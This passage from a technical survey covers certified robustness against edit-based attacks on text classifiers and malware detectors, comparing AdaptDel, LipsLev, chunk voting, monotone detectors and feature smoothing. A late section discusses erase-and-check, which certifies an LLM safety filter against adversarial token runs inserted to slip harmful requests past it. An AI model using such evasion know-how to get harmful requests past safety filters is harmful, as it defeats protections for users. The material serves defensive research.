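CERT-ED uses the same deletion rate for every text, which suits neither short texts nor long ones. At a 99% deletion rate, a news item of average length (38 words) keeps less than half a word per copy on average, and about two-thirds of the copies are empty. Accuracy on AG-News at that rate was 25%, the same as random guessing among four topics. But a 1,000-word text still has about 100 words after 90% deletion, and could probably lose many more and remain recognisable.

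In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues let the rate rise with the number of words, |x|:

ψ(x) = max(p_min, 1 − k/|x|).

Here p_min is the lowest rate allowed and k is the average number of words kept from a long text. The researchers chose k so that a text of average length has the rate p_min. If that rate is 90% and the average length is 230 words, k is 23. The table shows the result.

| Words in the text | Deletion rate | Words kept on average |
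|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 230 | 90% | 23 |
| 460 | 95% | 23 |
| 920 | 97.5% | 23 |

Without the minimum, a text of only 23 words would have a deletion rate of zero and could not receive a certificate.

A deletion rate that rises with text length complicates the proof. If the attacker inserts a word, the rate rises for every word, including those the attacker left alone. Random deletion can still reduce the original and attacked texts to the same shortened copies of their longest common subsequence. But the ratio between a copy's probabilities under the two texts is no longer constant, because the higher rate makes short copies more likely and long ones less likely.

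The proof therefore uses the base model that would lose the most votes. Finding it is a version of the knapsack problem, in which each possible copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original text and whose value is its probability under the attacked one. The copies that vote for the predicted class must have at least the total weight implied by the measured vote share, and we want the lowest total value they could have. We find it by taking copies in order of value per unit of weight, lowest first, until they reach the required weight. After an insertion, the longest copies come first, because the higher deletion rate makes them rarer.

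The resulting bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their common subsequence, so the algorithm can check a radius by going through the possible numbers of substitutions, insertions and deletions instead of the texts themselves. A radius of 10 has only 66 combinations.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses training data to find the best number of words to keep in each group. Huang and colleagues tested both versions on Yelp reviews, IMDB, SpamAssassin and LUN. The mean certified radius rose by more than 50% on average, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most two percentage points. The median certified cardinality rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude, equivalent to roughly five more words. Long texts gained the most, and results for the shorter Yelp reviews were mixed.

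### Bounding how fast the score can change

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) introduced LipsLev, which certifies robustness to character edits without random sampling. LipsLev limits how much a single edit can change the classifier's scores.

Let m(x) be the predicted class's lead over the next class. If one edit can change that lead by at most K, then r edits can change it by at most K · r, so the prediction is safe as long as

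K · r < m(x).

The Lipschitz constant K is the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs. With K = 1 and a lead of 2.4, the certified radius is 2.

We can find K for a neural network by bounding it for each layer and multiplying the results. Levenshtein distance compares sequences of symbols, but the layers inside a network output sequences of real-valued vectors, so LipsLev uses an extension called ERP distance. Replacing a vector u with v costs ‖u − v‖, the size of the difference, and inserting or deleting v costs ‖v‖.

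Each input character is represented as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the size of a vector is its largest entry, each edit adds exactly 1 to the ERP distance, which therefore equals Levenshtein distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes the training method, which divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant. This keeps the whole network's constant at or below 1, and a single run gives both the prediction and its certified radius.

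LipsLev works only for convolutional networks, which process a few neighbouring characters at a time, so the direct effect of an edit stays local. In a transformer such as RoBERTa, every token can influence every other within a single layer. RoBERTa's tokenizer makes this harder still, because one changed character can alter several tokens.

### LipsLev compared with smoothing

On AG-News, LipsLev classified 74.80% of unaltered texts correctly. Its verified accuracy, which is certified accuracy without the sampling error, was 38.80% at one character edit and 13.93% at two.

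Zargarbashi and colleagues report certified accuracies for CERT-ED on the same dataset. If they count edits in words, as CERT-ED's own experiments do, we can convert their results to characters by allowing two word edits for each character edit.

| Character edits | LipsLev | CERT-ED, converted from word edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.8% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 38.8% | at least 75.2% |
| 2 | 13.9% | at least 38.2% |

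Smoothing performs much better, even though the conversion puts it at a disadvantage. Part of the gap comes from the base models, since RoBERTa is a much stronger classifier than a convolutional network with a limited Lipschitz constant. But one advantage of smoothing is that it can use a model like RoBERTa.

LipsLev's certificates hold with certainty rather than at some confidence level. It is also faster, since it needs one run of the network where CERT-ED needs 5,000. The paper reports that LipsLev was four orders of magnitude faster than existing approaches.

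For a single character edit, one can also try every variant. Abad Rocamora's full headline has 77 characters, so with an alphabet of 100 symbols, about 15,000 texts are within one edit of it. Classifying them all takes only about three times as many runs as smoothing, works with any model and gives an exact answer. More than 88 million texts are within two edits, which is too many to check for each headline.

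*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks designed to be certifiable, still describes LipsLev as a first step in applying this approach to language. Some newer certificates for language models don't use edit distance. *CluCERT* (2025) counts only substituted tokens. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), which certifies inputs that combine text with continuous data, limits either the number of changed tokens or the length of a suffix added to the text. Neither paper's threat model covers a single word inserted in the middle of a sentence.

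## Other ways to bound the attacker

A threat model can limit where the attacker makes changes, or what kinds of change are possible, without counting edits. Some of these limits allow far larger changes than an edit ball does, but exclude some very small ones.

### Overwriting one region

In a patch attack, the attacker overwrites at most p contiguous bytes of a file. One defence cuts the file into consecutive chunks of z bytes, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote.

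A patch can change only the votes of the chunks it touches, and it touches at most

Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

of them, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The extra chunk allows for a patch that begins partway through a chunk. With p = 1,000 and z = 512, Δ is 3. A patch that begins on the last byte of a chunk does touch three: it covers one byte of the first, all 512 of the second and 487 of the third.

Each chunk that switches from malicious to benign reduces the lead of the malicious votes by two. If ties count as malicious, the detector still flags the file after the attack as long as

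n_mal − n_ben ≥ 2Δ,

where n_mal and n_ben are the numbers of malicious and benign votes. A 100,000-byte file has 196 chunks. If 120 of them vote malicious and 76 benign, the lead is 44, which is enough for Δ = 22. The certificate then covers any overwritten region of up to 10,752 bytes.

Overwriting 1,000 bytes can take 1,000 byte edits, while Huang and colleagues' smoothed detector had a median certified radius of 137 edits at its best setting. The chunk certificate also holds with certainty, because a file has few enough chunks to classify them all.

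Scattered changes are harder for chunk voting to withstand. Each substituted byte lies in only one chunk, so the file in the example can withstand any 22 substitutions. But 23 substitutions in 23 different malicious chunks could change the verdict, and an edit radius of 137 would cover all 23.

Inserting a single byte at the start of the file may change all 196 chunks, so the patch certificate gives no guarantee for the altered file, even though it is only one edit from the original.

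### Padding sections against inserted data

Gibert and colleagues adapted chunk voting to inserted data in 2024. Before cutting a file into chunks, their detector pads the headers and each section with zeros until their lengths are multiples of z. If an attacker adds a new section, the old sections still produce the same chunks. Each new chunk can add at most one benign vote, which reduces the lead by one instead of two, so they require a lead of only Δ.

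That condition is slightly too weak if new bytes share a chunk with old ones. Suppose a file has five malicious chunks and three benign ones. Its last chunk is malicious and contains 511 bytes. The attacker appends two bytes, so Δ is 2 and the lead of two meets the condition. But the first new byte completes the last chunk and may change its vote to benign, which makes the count 4 to 4. The second byte begins a new chunk, which may also vote benign, and the file is then classified as benign by 5 to 4. Requiring a lead of Δ + 1 would fix this.

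Padding prevents the problem when the new content has chunks of its own, but not when the attacker extends an existing section. A new section also needs an entry in the file's header. This changes at least one header chunk, so the lead can again shrink by Δ + 1 or more.

If an attacker inserts an instruction in the middle of the code, padding keeps the chunks of later sections the same, but the rest of the code section still shifts.

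### Tests of chunk voting

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied chunk voting to MalConv, dividing its two-megabyte input into between 4 and 24 chunks, called windows. Ordinary MalConv was 98.6% accurate in the paper's tests. The last column below gives certified accuracy against an attacker who overwrites one region no wider than a window.

| Windows | Approximate window size | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
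|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500,000 bytes | 98.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 250,000 bytes | 97.8% | 40.9% |
| 16 | 125,000 bytes | 93.3% | 49.2% |
| 24 | 83,000 bytes | 90.2% | 54.0% |

Smaller windows contain less evidence, so accuracy falls, but certified accuracy rises, probably because more files fill enough windows to be certifiable. A region of one window's width can touch two windows, so a certificate requires a lead of at least four votes. The method ignores windows that contain only padding, so a file that fills three windows or fewer can never have that lead. With eight windows, no file shorter than about 750,000 bytes can be certified.

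The threat model in *DRSM* also lets the attacker insert a contiguous run of bytes, but the proof assumes that the insertion leaves all other windows unchanged. An attack that inserted bytes into the header succeeded on 98% of files against MalConv and 78% against the version with eight windows. Saha and colleagues suggest that the insertion affected later windows by shifting their contents. With 24 windows the attack succeeded on only 1% of files, although the proof covers the attack no better than it does with eight. Appending bytes succeeded on 82.5% of files against MalConv and 7% against eight windows. The researchers did not test an attacker who changes something in every window, which they consider difficult but feasible.

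Gibert and colleagues used much smaller chunks, of 512 bytes, and their version of MalConv was 96.1% accurate on unaltered files of up to one megabyte. The next table gives its certified accuracy when the attacker overwrites or inserts an amount of data proportional to the file's size.

| Amount of data, as a share of the file | Overwritten | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
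| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | – | 43.1% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

Twenty percent of a 250,000-byte file is 50,000 bytes. The figures for inserted data use the condition that is slightly too weak, so the correct values are probably a little lower, mainly because of short files with few chunks.

The combined attack reduced ordinary MalConv's detection rate to 33.0%. Under the same attack, the chunk-based detector still flagged 85.2% of the malicious files, above the 81.6% its certificates had guaranteed.

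The guarantee fails once the attacker adds as much data as the file contains, because the new chunks can outvote the old ones. The appended-section attack in Huang and colleagues' tests added a median of 2.10 MB, about eight times the size of a typical file. No majority vote over equal-sized chunks can certify a file against an addition that large.

### Ordering programs by what an attacker can make

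Gimenez and colleagues limit the attacker to a set of transformations, such as adding a section or a function call, and let the attacker apply them any number of times. They write P ≤ Q if these transformations can turn program P into program Q. A detector is robust if, whenever it flags P, it also flags every Q with P ≤ Q.

Two conditions guarantee this. No permitted transformation may lower any of the features φ that the detector computes from a program, and raising a feature must never lower the detector's score f. Then P ≤ Q implies

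φ(P) ≤ φ(Q), and therefore f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(Q)),

so a program whose score is above the threshold stays above it. Features and models with these properties are called monotone.

The number of imported functions is monotone if the attacker can only add functions. The researchers rule out histograms of byte values because these are not monotone. For example, adding nonzero bytes lowers the proportion of zero bytes.

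They also prove that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone model with suitably chosen features. This result is of limited use because the detector's own verdict, 0 or 1, would qualify as such a feature. Finding monotone features that distinguish malware from harmless programs is still difficult.

A monotone detector can allow two megabytes of appended data as easily as two bytes, which no useful edit ball can do. But the guarantee depends on assumptions about which removals are impossible. Gimenez and colleagues assume that attackers can't remove imported functions, which may be false for an attacker who has the source code or uses a packer.

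Even a small change can break the assumption. If the attacker replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with a call to an equivalent function, the count for CreateFile falls by one. Adding the two functions' counts gives a feature that stays the same. The researchers' second method, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It is robust to a transformation only if it has learned from those examples how the transformation affects the features, so the researchers describe it as empirically robust rather than certified.

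### The cost of a score that never falls

Gimenez and colleagues compared their own 40 hand-picked features with EMBER, a standard set of more than two thousand features for Windows programs. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files, limiting each attack to one minute. AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees.

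| Features | Model | AUC | Resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 selected by hand | boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 selected by hand | monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| EMBER, without features that the example attacks lowered | monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| EMBER, combined by ERDALT | monotone neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |

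Of these six detectors, only the monotone trees with hand-selected features have a guarantee, and they are by far the least accurate. Making the model monotone did not help with the full EMBER feature set, because attackers can lower many of those features. The choice of features seems to have mattered more than the model. With the 40 features, even ordinary boosted trees resisted nearly every attack, though their robustness is not proven.

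Monotone detectors lose accuracy because they can't treat harmless content as evidence that a program is harmless. If they did, an attacker could evade them by adding that content to malware. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites an earlier monotone detector whose detection rate fell by about 13%, and presents MalSets, a design for Android apps that avoids most of the loss.

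MalSets treats an app as a set of strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. A neural network turns each string into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, the detector keeps the largest number across all strings, then computes a monotone score from these maxima. Adding strings can raise the maxima but never lower them.

If a detector adds up evidence, an attacker can lower its score by adding harmless strings. For example, if one string contributes +3 and each harmless string contributes −0.5, ten harmless strings bring the total down to −2. If the detector takes the maximum instead, the result stays at 3 however many harmless strings the attacker adds. The network that processes individual strings doesn't have to be monotone, which gives MalSets more freedom than earlier designs.

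In tests on apps from a 30-month period, none of five families of attack evaded MalSets, and its F1 score under attack was the highest of all the detectors. It can also use strings that did not exist at training time, which matters because 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year.

The guarantee requires every string from the original app to remain in the altered one. Changing one letter of a web address is a single byte edit, but it removes one string from the set and adds another, so the guarantee no longer applies. An edit ball of radius 1 includes that change. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove or obfuscate strings, but leave both out of their threat model.

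### Distances between feature vectors

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply smoothing to a program's features instead of its bytes. They divide the 2,381 EMBER features into groups of about 50. To classify a file, they make 50 altered copies of its feature vector, and the copies vote. In the settings they describe for training, each copy has a random 20% of the groups set to zero, and 10% of the remaining features receive random noise with standard deviation σ = 0.3. The certified radius is

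R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is a lower bound on the winning class's vote share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In the researchers' example, 90 votes out of 100 give p ≈ 0.78 and R ≈ 0.23.

The certificate covers every feature vector x′ whose straight-line distance from the original vector x is less than R. To apply it to files, we would need a bound on how far a given change to a file can move its features, but the paper does not provide one. For example, one EMBER feature is the file's size in bytes. Unless the detector rescales that feature, appending one byte changes it by 1, which exceeds a radius of 0.23.

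Even as a statement about features, the certificate lacks a valid proof. The formula comes from a method that adds Gaussian noise to every number in the input. Here, a given feature is unchanged in 72% of the copies, zero in 20% and noisy in only 8%.

Suppose the base model votes malicious if one particular feature is either zero or above 5, and the file's value is just above 5. About 96% of the copies then vote malicious. With 48 of 50 votes, the formula gives a radius of more than 0.2. But the attacker can reverse the prediction with an arbitrarily small change, by lowering the feature to just below 5. The unchanged copies then all switch, and only about 24% of all copies still vote malicious.

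The researchers tested their detector on malware that an automatic tool had rewritten without changing its behaviour. The unprotected model detected 99.80% of the rewritten files and the smoothed one 99.86%, so the rewriting posed almost no challenge to either. Most rewritten files had feature vectors more than 99% similar to those of the originals, by the researchers' measure.

The two models differed clearly only when Giri and colleagues also disturbed the features artificially. With 10% of the groups disturbed, the unprotected model detected 94.77% and the smoothed model detected 99.86%. With 40% disturbed, they detected 84.14% and 99.60%, respectively. However, the researchers altered the feature vectors directly, so a working program with those features may not exist. The disturbances also resembled those used in training, which favoured the smoothed model.

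### Inserted runs in text

For text, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) limits how many runs of tokens an attacker can insert and how long they can be. The paper considers a safety filter that labels requests to a language model as harmful or safe. An attacker may be able to get a harmful request past the filter by adding a run of tokens, which can be meaningless to a human reader.

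The erase-and-check defence first runs the filter on the request as received. It then erases one token from the end, two tokens, and so on up to d tokens, and runs the filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the defence labels the request harmful.

If the attacker appended at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request, so the defence catches every such attack on a request whose original form the filter flags. To cover insertions elsewhere, it has to try erasing each contiguous block, or each combination, of tokens that the attacker might have inserted. The table shows how the number of filter runs grows with the length n of the received request, with an example for n = 36 and d = 20.

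| What the attacker may insert | Filter runs grow in proportion to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One run of up to d tokens at the end | d | 21 |
| One run of up to d tokens anywhere | nd | 531 |
| k runs of up to d tokens each | (nd)^k | up to about 520,000 for k = 2 |
| Up to d separate tokens anywhere | n^d | about 55 billion |

The last row describes an edit-distance attacker who can only insert tokens. The defence checks every text that can be made by deleting up to the allowed number of tokens from the received text. Much longer insertions are feasible to check if the inserted tokens must form a few runs. With DistilBERT, a small language model, as the filter, checking a safe request for one inserted run of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds on average, while checking for six separate tokens took 28 seconds.

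Certified accuracy on harmful requests equals the filter's accuracy on the unaltered requests, so it does not fall as d grows. It was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, which the researchers trained for the task and tested on 120 harmful requests.

A filter that flagged everything would also score 100%, so how it handles safe requests matters just as much. DistilBERT accepted 98.3% of them when checking for a single run of up to 30 tokens, and Llama 2 accepted 97% when checking for up to 20 tokens at the end. But the safe requests were simple ones written by ChatGPT, on topics such as solar energy and Marie Curie. "Tell me how not to commit fraud" would be harder, because erasing "not" leaves a harmful request. If the filter correctly flags that request, the defence must also reject the original.

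Erase-and-check labels a request harmful if any shortened version is flagged, whereas smoothing counts votes. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened requests could certify at most d/2 appended tokens, where d is the maximum number of tokens erased. Acting on a single flag makes sense because attackers have little reason to make safe requests look harmful. A low voting threshold suits malware detection for the same reason.

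The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who changes or deletes even one token of the original request. It would apply to data appended to a program file, but erasing 2.1 megabytes one byte at a time would take 2.1 million runs of the detector.

### The limits side by side

The next table shows which changes each kind of certificate can cover if the classifier's margin is large enough. The row for chunk voting is for a detector that pads sections and uses the corrected condition for inserted data.

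| Limit on the attacker | Scattered substitutions | One insertion | Long append | Moved block | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most r edits | up to r | yes | no | only a short move | no |
| Overwritten or added region, with chunk voting | a few | only if other chunks stay aligned | less than the file's own length | if the region includes everything that shifts | no |
| Additions only, with a monotone score | only if no feature falls | only if no feature falls | any length | if the features ignore order | only if no feature falls |
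| Distance between feature vectors | not shown for files | not shown for files | not shown for files | not shown for files | not shown for files |
| Inserted runs, with erase-and-check | no | yes | up to d tokens | no | no |
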